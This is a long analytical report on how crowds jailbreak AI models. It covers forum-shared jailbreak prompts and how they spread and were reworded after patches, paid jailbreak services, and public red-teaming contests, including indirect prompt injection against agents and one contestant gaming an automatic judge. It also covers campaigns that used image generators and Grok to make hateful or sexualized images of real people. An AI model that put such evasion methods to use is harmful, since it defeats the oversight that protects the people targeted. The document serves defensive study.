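Twitch users built defenses faster than the company did. On August 14, 2021, a developer called Sery asked for examples of raid messages, and within a couple of weeks had a moderation bot with several anti-raid features. The bot checked accounts against shared ban lists, and two months later more than 55,000 channels were using it. Streamers told Han and colleagues that such tools helped a great deal, but nobody measured how many raids the tools stopped.

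Shared lists of bots take almost no effort to use, but they are always somewhat out of date. Streamers passed around a list of more than 1,800 bots from one family, and some complained that new names appeared faster than anyone could ban the old ones. Cai and colleagues explain that bans could also add to the disruption, because each one produced a notice in the chat and a tool that banned hundreds of bots could bury the conversation.

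Verification is meant to limit how many accounts raiders can create. Twitch already let streamers require a verified email address, but users complained that one address could serve many accounts. Twitch added phone verification late in the wave of raids. One streamer interviewed called the new tools "really nice" and wondered why they had taken so long. Han and colleagues think that established measures, such as extra identity checks, limits on account creation and a delay before new accounts can chat, might have prevented many of the attacks. They did not compare raids before and after Twitch added phone verification.

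These checks burden the people under attack. According to one streamer on Reddit, almost all streamers refused to require a verified email address because they did not want to lose potential chatters. One viewer wrote that they leave channels that let only followers chat. A large channel can absorb such losses, but many of the raiders' targets were small channels trying to grow. Users also reported that Twitch's automatic word filter often blocked ordinary LGBTQ terms, so streamers who turned it on to stop homophobic abuse could have their own conversations censored.

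Streamers were happiest with the "panic button," a tool that locks down the chat with one press and lets the streamer reopen it after the raid, so the chat is restricted only when necessary. Volunteers built the first versions, and Twitch released its own, Shield Mode, in November 2022, more than a year after the worst of the raids. An AI company could similarly tighten its limits for a few hours, but it would first have to notice the attack, and a crowd of jailbreakers is much harder to spot than a raid on a live chat.

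The case for verification transfers more easily to chatbots, because a Sybil attack on a chatbot also needs many easily created accounts, and a phone number is usually harder to get than an email address. Verification does much less against a crowd of real people. In March 2022, streamers on Cozy.tv, a far-right livestreaming site, organized a new wave of raids against women and LGBTQ+ streamers on Twitch. People carried out these raids by hand, and Han and colleagues judge that defenses against bots would probably not have deterred them.

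## Communities that share jailbreak prompts

Strangers may still be copying a jailbreak prompt months after somebody posted it, whereas a raid is over quickly. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, the first year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts.

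### Collecting and grouping the prompts

The researchers drew on 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts, and two existing datasets. They usually counted a prompt as a jailbreak if the person who posted it had tagged it as one, or if it came from a forum or site devoted to jailbreaks. As a check, three people independently labeled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. The labels show what a prompt's writer was trying to do, not whether the prompt worked.

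To find related prompts, the researchers compared every pair of jailbreaks by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Turning "cat" into "carts" takes two insertions, so their distance is 2. A common way to convert this distance into a similarity score is to divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1, which gives 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 for this pair. Identical texts score 1. The researchers linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5, then used an algorithm to find groups with many strong links inside them and few to the outside. Two prompts that barely resemble each other can still be grouped together if intermediate versions connect them.

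Shen and colleagues identified 131 groups of prompts, which they call "communities," a standard term in network analysis. Because the groups consist of prompts rather than people, their number doesn't measure how many circles of jailbreakers exist. Two users whose prompts fall in the same group may never have had any contact, and one user's prompts may fall in several groups. The method also misses anyone who borrows an idea and rewrites it in completely new words.

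An AI company could compare incoming prompts in the same way. Matching them by meaning instead of wording would catch more rewritten jailbreaks, but it would probably also flag many harmless users, because most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and storytelling.

### How a prompt spreads and changes

Somebody finds a jailbreak, often by trial and error, and posts it. Other people try it and report back. Shen and colleagues found that comments under these posts were often about whether the prompt worked. Some sites made this testing more systematic. Fortune (2023) described one where visitors could add jailbreaks, try other people's and vote them up or down. This lets a crowd sort prompts that work from those that don't without a leader.

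Of the 803 accounts, 632 shared only one jailbreak each, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that most were amateurs. But 28 accounts curated jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts across three servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models. The study does not show that the 28 accounts worked together.

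About nine in ten groups of jailbreak prompts stayed small, with fewer than nine prompts each. On average, these small groups involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger groups involved 24 accounts and seven sources and lasted 208 days. The earliest large group began on one Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants appeared on other forums and on Discord about a month later. Prompts typically reached websites last, 23 days on average after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

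Some users deliberately slowed the spread of jailbreak prompts. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found Discord comments asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

The places where people shared jailbreaks also changed. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord accounted for at least 62 percent of the jailbreaks each month. From September on, prompt-collection websites accounted for more than 75 percent. Shen and colleagues think users had begun to offer jailbreaks packaged with a model as a service, and to use the forums more for advertising. A move to private servers may also have made Discord's share look smaller, because the researchers could see only six Discord servers, which they had found through a public directory.

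The evidence that the crowd improved its prompts is weaker. Jailbreaks grew longer over the year, with peaks in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT, which is consistent with people adding text to get around new safeguards. But longer prompts were not significantly more successful in the researchers' tests, and the groups that appeared last were not necessarily the most effective.

### What happened after a fix

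To test the prompts, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, from malware to legal advice. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups, combined every prompt with every question, and asked each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 samples. They also tried 129 prompts from the smaller groups. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it. The table shows how often three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, gave an answer.

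| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Largest groups, average | Largest groups, best prompt | Smaller groups, average | Smaller groups, best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
| June | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| November | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The first column is high because the model hardly restricted some subjects. In March, without any jailbreak, it answered 97 percent of the questions about political lobbying but only 5 percent of those about illegal activity. The average jailbreak raised the second figure to 52 percent, and that increase is a better measure of what the prompts added.

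By November, users who pasted in a well-known jailbreak were less likely to get an answer than users who asked without one. The new version of the model refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of these prompts. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves.

Despite that safeguard, three prompts from the smaller groups still worked more than 80 percent of the time, and two of them came from Discord. Obscure prompts had already been nearly as effective as well-known ones, so a company that defends only against popular prompts will leave working ones in circulation. Light rewording also raised the average success rate of the well-known prompts from 10 percent to between 27 and 39 percent, depending on the method, and often took fewer than ten tries. The researchers used software to reword the prompts, so the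 result shows how easily a crowd could have revised its prompts but not how often it did.

Revising a patched prompt still works in some cases. Malwarebytes, a security company, describes how researchers at another company, Mindgard, reported a prompt that produced forbidden images to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard changed the prompt slightly and still got concerning images.

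### Changes since 2023

The success rates in the table are out of date, because companies have since replaced all three versions of the model and safeguards have changed. The best of three add-on filters that Shen and colleagues tested lowered the average success rate by only nine percentage points. By 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running safety classifiers that can stop the model from responding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has further to go before it reaches anything dangerous.

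A single successful jailbreak is also less significant than it was in 2023. The best prompts then worked on almost every subject in the test, but a prompt that defeats a 2026 safeguard may work for one task and not another. Anthropic classifies jailbreaks as minor if they get only borderline or probably harmless answers, narrow if they unlock one specific harmful behavior, and universal if they unlock a whole class of harmful behaviors.

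*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches Reddit, Discord, X and GitHub for posts containing certain keywords, then uses a language model to judge which ones describe a real weakness. The system gives each prompt a risk score that combines technical features with social ones, such as how widely people have adopted it. The researchers tested 198 prompts from January to May 2025 on nine commercial models and found that a prompt's success on one model was a poor guide to its success on another.

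In 2023, by contrast, the best prompts written for ChatGPT worked at least 91 percent of the time on four other companies' models. The comparison is rough because that figure describes only the most effective prompts. If jailbreaks have become more specific to each model, a crowd has to search again for every product, and a prompt posted for one chatbot works on fewer of the others. One exception is a simple prompt that had worked on ChatGPT and also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

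Gasmi and colleagues also describe a loose division of labor between platforms, in which Reddit users make early discoveries, Discord users test them together in real time, GitHub users store the prompts that work, and X users publicize them. This description comes from earlier literature, and Gasmi and colleagues' own data are a snapshot that cannot show a prompt moving through these stages. Shen and colleagues' dates show that prompts tended to start on Reddit or Discord, which fits part of the description. Nobody assigns these roles, and a prompt can skip any stage.

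### Why people take part

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews in December 2022 and January 2023 with 28 people who attacked language models. The researchers began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google.

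The participants' main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm that language models could do. *Summon a demon and bind it*, the later journal version, calls the activity a team effort even though the participants belonged to no formal team. Many took ideas from each other's prompts and were careful to give credit. One person who had compiled a popular set of examples stressed that most of them were other people's work. Such recognition may be one reason people post their discoveries instead of keeping them to themselves.

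The 28 participants said they had no interest in causing harm. That is believable of them, but it is weak evidence about jailbreakers in general. The researchers looked for people who shared their methods openly, and acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. They also define the activity they studied as non-malicious, so part of the finding follows from the definition. They finished the interviews two months after ChatGPT's release, before there was much of a market for jailbreaks.

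Motives matter to a defender because they affect what people do after a refusal or a ban. A curious person may lose interest or prefer to report the weakness, especially if there is a reward or an organized contest. But people who make money from a jailbreak have a reason to revise it each time it stops working.

### Closed forums

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the best-known public forum for jailbreaks, in December 2025. It had more than 229,000 members by then, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site. Membership greatly overstates participation, however. In Shen and colleagues' 2023 data, the forum had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts had posted a jailbreak there.

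WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reported that a member had used the forum to request a fake image of a real woman, but Reddit said it banned the forum for violating its rule against breaking the site. PiunikaWeb reported that displaced members were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms. Around the same time, X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from January 2026.

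A ban like this makes prompts harder for casual users to find and may break up a group whose members knew each other only through the forum. Committed members are the most likely to move to a private server, where the model's developer can't easily read their posts. No study has measured whether jailbreaking fell after the ban.

### Paid jailbreaks

Some people sell jailbreak prompts instead of sharing them for free. A June 2026 *Flash Report* from ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, cited a forum user who said that Telegram channels and bots were selling cheap jailbreak prompts. One Telegram user claimed to have working jailbreaks for nearly every major model but gave no prices. ZeroFox did not test these offers, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

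Sharing jailbreaks can turn into a business. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim. On March 31, Trim posted a free tutorial on jailbreaking Claude, and another user replied with supporting technical details. By June 21, Trim was offering the same audience a tool that scanned websites for weaknesses, with the jailbreaks built in. Trim claimed to have bought access to Claude from a reseller on Telegram for $4. The first 50 testers were to get the tool free, and the article gives no sales figures.

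A person who buys access to a jailbroken chatbot doesn't need to understand the jailbreak or even see it. Kriminal is a subscription chatbot for criminals that advertises on the open web. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that the security company ThreatDown found Kriminal was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. If so, Kriminal would be a relay, a service that forwards other people's requests to a model through its own accounts. Grok's provider could then cut off many of Kriminal's customers by finding and closing a few accounts.

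Other sellers avoid the large companies' models. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service sold as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The security company Sophos found that Luciferus could write malware. If a service like this runs on a model that anyone can download, no outside provider has logs to inspect or accounts to ban.

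Many customers probably get much less than they pay for. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on a Russian study of "hacker AI" services that cost $60 to $700. The researchers examined the leaked source code of one service and found that it ran an ordinary open model instructed to act as if it had no restrictions. Its answers repeated public articles on computer security, and the advertised port scanner and virus generator did not exist. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. Counting advertisements or registered users would greatly overstate the danger from this service.

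### Claims in the days after a release

Jailbreakers often announce success soon after a new model comes out. Inie and colleagues noted that people published failures within hours of each major release in the period they studied. Similar claims followed Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strict safeguards against hacking, on June 9, 2026. The next day, ZeroFox found a Russian-speaking forum user who claimed to have bypassed its restrictions and shared a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had got past the model's filters within two days.

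These announcements are weak evidence of a serious failure. The forum user boasted partly about extracting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, but Anthropic publishes those. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered another claim, made in the days after the launch, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak. At the end of June, Anthropic described all the jailbreaks reported so far as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one. Anthropic and the jailbreakers have opposing interests in how serious the jailbreaks appear.

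The discovery with the greatest consequences came from researchers at Amazon, not a forum. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. After learning of their report, the US government restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could do everything in the report. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests from programmers. That percentage applies only to the technique as Amazon reported it, and a crowd could develop variants that get past the classifier more often.

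### What defenders learn from open sharing

When a jailbreak prompt is posted on a public forum, both attackers and the model's developer can read it. The developer can test the prompt, search its logs for it and work on the weakness behind it. Inie and colleagues found that model developers used the collections of a few prolific jailbreakers in this way, at a time when they urgently needed testers of their own. Monitoring systems like PrompTrend also depend on prompts being public. The Discord group that kept its prompts off public sites for more than three months denied defenders this information.

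Publishing a jailbreak prompt also gives it to people who could never have written it. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is, and one of its four criteria is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score on that criterion, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero. Anthropic now accepts private reports through HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws, so people who want a weakness fixed no longer have to publish it to get the company's attention.

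Whether a public post does more good than harm depends largely on how long the weakness takes to fix. If the company can block the prompt and its likely variants within a day, it learns about the weakness and few people have time to misuse it. If the fix takes months, every new reader of the post could misuse the prompt, and a private report would have been much safer.

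## Public jailbreaking contests as measurements of a crowd

Forum posts show which jailbreaks people chose to share, but not how many people tried and failed. A contest can show how many people succeeded and how many failed, because the organizer chooses the target and logs every attempt. A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws to it privately, can also provide both counts.

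### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a pair of safety classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's reply. The company trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invitation-only bounty in which Anthropic first tested a prototype. The company invited 405 people from 800 applications, and about 183 took an active part. Each looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning here a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

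Anthropic paid $95,000 and received 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, even counting answers with as little as half the detail an unguarded model would give. At a stricter standard, the most successful person answered six questions across all of their reports combined. But the prototype would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for practical use.

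The researchers combined each person's reports because an attacker can use several jailbreaks, but they did not combine reports from different people, as an organized crowd would. Their counts for each question give a rough idea of what pooling would have achieved. At the half-detail standard, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so the participants together had answers to all ten. Those answers might not have been very useful, because the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading. Still, scoring people one at a time can miss what they could achieve together.

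In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week, according to its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level, and an automatic grader showed them whether each answer was detailed enough to pass. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

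Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly 11 hours and 900 chats per person. In a chart in the post, 339 is the number of people who passed the first level, so the participant count may leave out those who failed it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants passed them all in the last two days, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Anthropic judged that one entrant, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's jailbreak was borderline because it needed parts of the answer to the last question as input. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not qualify as universal.

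A success rate of one in 339 would be reassuring only if every attacker had to find a jailbreak alone. If the winning team had posted its method on a forum, the other participants could have used it the same day.

### Gray Swan's contest for attacking agents

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a much larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes 44 simulated settings in which 22 models acted as agents with tools, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records. Participants tried to make an agent break its rules, for example by getting the clerk to show them another patient's file. Depending on the task, they talked to the agent directly or used indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent reads while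 working for someone else.

The organizers hid the models' names and released the tasks in four weekly waves. Automatic judges scored the attacks, and participants could appeal the scores, ultimately to a person at the institute. Prizes went to participants who succeeded often, quickly, or first against a target. Gray Swan (2025) put the total prize money at $171,800.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, an average of roughly 900 attempts and 31 successes per person. Participants broke every model on every type of task it faced. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27 percent of sessions, compared with 6 percent for direct ones.

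Some of these successes were only technical. One task was to make an agent write in French, which its instructions prohibited. A participant asked it to repeat "week-end," a French word that looks English, 100 times, and the judge accepted this. Zou and colleagues found other such cases by reading a subset of the submissions but did not estimate how common they were.

### Contests and bounties in 2026

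Gray Swan's next large contest covered only indirect prompt injection and set a stricter standard for success. The agent had to carry out a harmful action and also give the user a final reply that hid it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competing for a share of $40,000 made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors.

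The table compares the three public contests. The number of attempts per success depends heavily on what counted as a success, so it is not a ranking of the defenses.

| Contest | People | Attempts | Successes | What counted as a success | Attempts per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 339 | More than 300,000 | 4 | Detailed answers to all eight questions | About 75,000 |
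| Gray Swan, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1,800,000 | More than 62,000 | One agent breaks one rule | About 29 |
| Gray Swan, 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | One harmful action, hidden from the user | About 31 |

A more recent bounty tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's documentation, as reported by SC Media, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. They found only two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, which Anthropic described as simple. The safeguards also interrupted some users' work. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of all sessions, including those in which they were right to stop a request.

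The bounty could not show what people would find after the model's release. The Amazon report that preceded the model's temporary withdrawal came within weeks of the release. Anthropic did not consider the reported technique universal either, so the finding does not contradict the bounty's main result.

### Who produces the successes

Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 participants in the 2026 contest, about 11 percent of the total, accounted for roughly 88 percent of the successes. These 50 people averaged about 150 successes each, compared with two or three for everyone else.

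The top 50 also accounted for roughly 88 percent of the attempts, at nearly 5,000 each compared with about 80 for everyone else. If the same people led both rankings, they succeeded about as often per attempt as the others did, and their advantage would lie largely in persistence rather than greater skill. Skill could still matter, because good attackers may stay longer, choose harder targets or use attempts to look for a method they can reuse.

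The attacks that worked widely are better evidence of unusual skill. The researchers grouped successful attacks with nearly the same wording. The largest group's 63 attacks all came from one person, and together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the next four groups also had a single author each. A few people can therefore find methods that work unusually widely, and an organized crowd needs only one such member who is willing to share.

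Neither of the 2025 contests published a comparable breakdown by person. The 2026 figures also come from people who chose to enter a security contest, so they may not describe a forum of casual users. Gray Swan announced a new challenge in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes and an interface meant for people of all backgrounds, which could eventually provide a broader sample.

### Reusing an attack on other models and tasks

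An attack is more useful to a crowd if it also works on other targets. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model in their contest. How well an attack transferred depended mainly on how robust its original target was. The 44 attacks in this sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest targets, worked 0 percent of the time on Opus 4.5.

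Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, along with shared weaknesses among models from one developer. Gasmi and colleagues tested prompts collected from public forums and found that success on one model was a poor guide to success on another. The pattern may help explain this result, because if most of those prompts had beaten only easy targets, they would not be expected to work on harder ones.

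An attack often failed the second time, even on the model it had originally jailbroken. A person who copies an attack may need several tries, and a company that tests a reported jailbreak only once could wrongly conclude that it does not work.

Most attacks in the 2025 contest were specific to one task and one model, but some needed only a few changed words to work on others. Zou and colleagues describe one that succeeded on about half of the tasks on three Gemini models and a third on two models from other companies.

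They also tested roughly what a newcomer could do with a crowd's accumulated work. They selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per task, the models broke their rules on 20 to 60 percent of tasks. With 10 to 100 attacks per task, most models broke their rules on nearly all tasks. Contestants had needed about 29 attempts per success while searching for attacks, but someone who had the collection could often succeed on the first try.

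### More attempts, more successes

In the 2026 contest, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The curves did not flatten, as they would have if participants had been running out of attacks that worked. For several models the curve steepened for a while, probably because someone had found an effective method and begun to reuse it.

The researchers removed exact duplicates but counted an attack with one changed word as new. Thousands of successes could therefore come from a much smaller number of weaknesses. The results do not show that participants kept finding new weaknesses at a steady rate, or how quickly they ran out of them.

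Anthropic's later bounties used a stricter measure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives the results for three versions of the classifiers.

| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts per serious jailbreak |
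| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | About 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | About 113,000 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | About 114,000 |

The newer versions seem to be about twice as hard to break, but two and five are small numbers, and luck could explain much of the difference. At the newer versions' rate, a crowd that made a million attempts would find about nine serious jailbreaks, assuming its members searched as well as the bounty's participants and nobody interrupted them.

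Four of the jailbreaks against the oldest version answered all eight questions at the half-detail standard, and participants estimated that finding one took 27 hours on average. The one jailbreak that did this against the combined classifier took 100 hours. These figures are for people working alone, and none of the bounties tested how much faster a group would be. A group of 27 could finish a 27-hour search in an hour if the work divides easily, but extra people would add little if it depends on one person slowly refining an idea.

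Attackers spent 1,700 hours on the final version in the paper without finding a universal jailbreak. In the bounty for the two-stage version, no participant got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort. When a bounty produces no universal jailbreak, the result therefore applies to people with roughly the same skill and equipment as its participants.

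### Secrecy, rules and artificial tasks

Contests put many attackers in front of the same system but discourage them from cooperating. A person competing to be first has little reason to post a half-finished method, and bounties often forbid it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, replies and findings under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI (2026) later raised the stakes by doubling its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, and Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports a further increase in the company's general program for security flaws.

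Some participants worked together, such as the winning team in Anthropic's contest. But none of the published results compare people who shared methods with people who worked alone, the comparison that would be most useful for a threat model of organized crowds. Similar attacks from different participants don't show that they shared methods, because they may have started from techniques that were already public.

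If real attackers share more than contestants do, the contests underestimate how successful those attackers would be. Other features of the contests tend to overestimate it. Participants learned at once from Anthropic's grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone planning to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Participants in the 2026 contest could see the agent's whole conversation before writing an attack, and the organizers asked companies to switch off their additional filters. A participant who made hundreds of attempts in Anthropic's public test might have lost an ordinary account long before succeeding.

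The participants were also unusually well behaved. Anthropic chose people for its first bounty partly for their ethical judgment, and OpenAI vets its applicants. Such people are unlikely to buy stolen accounts or hide their methods from the company. These biases do not fully cancel out, so a contest's success rate is better for comparing two versions of a defense than for forecasting how often a hostile crowd will succeed.

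### Rapid response

Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged during the public test, but a company running a commercial service can repair a safeguard during an attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) studies how to do this from only a few observed cases of a new jailbreak. The defender has a language model write many variants of these cases, a step called proliferation. The defender then trains a filter on the variants so that the filter learns the general method and not just the wording of one prompt.

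In their tests, this substantially reduced the success of both the jailbreaks the filter had seen and different ones it had not. Refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. Generating variants was important to the result. This fits what happened in 2023, when light rewording revived many of the ChatGPT jailbreaks that OpenAI had blocked.

The clearest production case is the classifier that Anthropic trained to block the technique in the Amazon report. It is evidence that a company can make a targeted repair. Anthropic has not said whether it generated variants as Peng and colleagues propose, so the classifier is not evidence that their method works in production.

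Fast repairs matter more when attackers share their methods. If a jailbreaker uses a new method five times a day and tells nobody, a repair after one day allows five uses and a repair after ten days allows 50. If the number of users doubles every day and each uses the method five times a day, a repair after one day still allows five uses, but a repair after ten days allows 5,115. Few jailbreaks spread that fast. In Shen and colleagues' data from 2023, most groups of related prompts stayed small, and even the successful ones took weeks to move between platforms. A slow repair still allows many uses of the rare prompt that spreads quickly, and a company cannot easily tell in advance which prompt that will be.

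Fixing a jailbreak also requires examples of it. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of certain universal jailbreaks that people find on public forums. Its own classifiers are poor at finding jailbreaks that stay private, because a successful jailbreak is usually one they failed to flag. Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, in the hope of catching them during the failed attempts that precede a success. This works less well if one member of a group makes the failed attempts and another uses the successful jailbreak.

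Some weaknesses can't be fixed with new training examples alone. Anthropic's original reply classifier could not see the user's prompt, but some replies were recognizable as harmful only when read with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that reads both and published the design a year after the original.

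## Groups that make abusive images with commercial generators

Some 4chan users have held contests to get commercial image generators to make sexual pictures of famous women. Unlike contests that companies authorize, which use invented targets, these target real people without the company's permission. One of these contests probably produced the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024. In two other incidents, people used Microsoft's image tool to make racist propaganda in 2023, and asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in photos on X around New Year 2026. The three incidents varied widely in how organized they were.

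### Propaganda made with Bing

In early October 2023, Microsoft gave all Bing users free access to DALL-E 3, a new OpenAI model that followed complicated instructions better than its rivals. Within days, 4chan users were using it to make antisemitic and anti-immigrant images to post elsewhere. 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* quotes an invitation in one thread to join in making "propaganda for fun."

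Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) describes a visual guide that participants shared, which compared good and bad examples and recommended images that were funny, provocative and easy to understand. The guide spread on /pol/ and on 8kun, a similar site, and a white supremacist writer promoted it on his website. Other posts discussed ways around Microsoft's filters. A newcomer could therefore learn the style and the workarounds without speaking to anyone. No account of the campaign mentions a leader who assigned tasks.

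Bellingcat counted 254 posts on /pol/ containing the tool's address in the first days of October. Media Matters, a media watchdog, found that users had shared a link to it hundreds of times. Those posts received more than 100,000 replies in total, many of which included an apparent AI image. These figures don't show how many people took part, since one anonymous user can post many times.

Microsoft filtered requests in two stages. The first refused some prompts, apparently by checking them against a list of words, and the second checked the generated image for unsafe content. Bellingcat found both easy to get around. Microsoft told reporters it was adding guardrails, and the OECD incident database entry *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023) says the company blocked prompts and improved safeguards. Microsoft gave no figures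 for how much this reduced the number of hateful images.

### The game behind the Taylor Swift images

The fake sexual images of Taylor Swift drew millions of views. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that Graphika, a social network analysis company, traced them to 4chan, where users were playing a kind of game to see whether they could make sexual and sometimes violent pictures of well-known women. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) adds that they had competed daily for weeks to find words that would get past the filters on services such as Microsoft Designer and DALL-E.

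A daily competition encourages people to build on one another's attempts, because players get a new goal and new examples every day and are not bound by nondisclosure agreements. However, the news reports do not cover how often players reused each other's wording. Graphika also found that Swift was not the community's most frequent target, so the famous images are a poor guide to everything the group made.

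404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports that Microsoft added protections to Designer after journalists linked the images of Swift to it, and names a Telegram channel as a source of the images. Microsoft also warned that users who repeatedly tried to make forbidden content could lose access. OpenAI said that nobody had made the images with ChatGPT or its API. X blocked searches for Swift for a few days.

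Meanwhile, her fans flooded X with a supportive hashtag and flattering pictures. They would probably have looked more like a campaign than the 4chan players did to a detector that checks only for many accounts posting similar things at once.

### Grok and the edited photos

On X, users can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posts the result in the same public thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that people who wanted a fake sexual image previously had to find a tool, supply a photo, generate the image in private and then distribute it elsewhere, steps that Grok combined into one.

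Requests surged after December 31, 2025, when Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The New York Times journalists used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 of the images and another to judge which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

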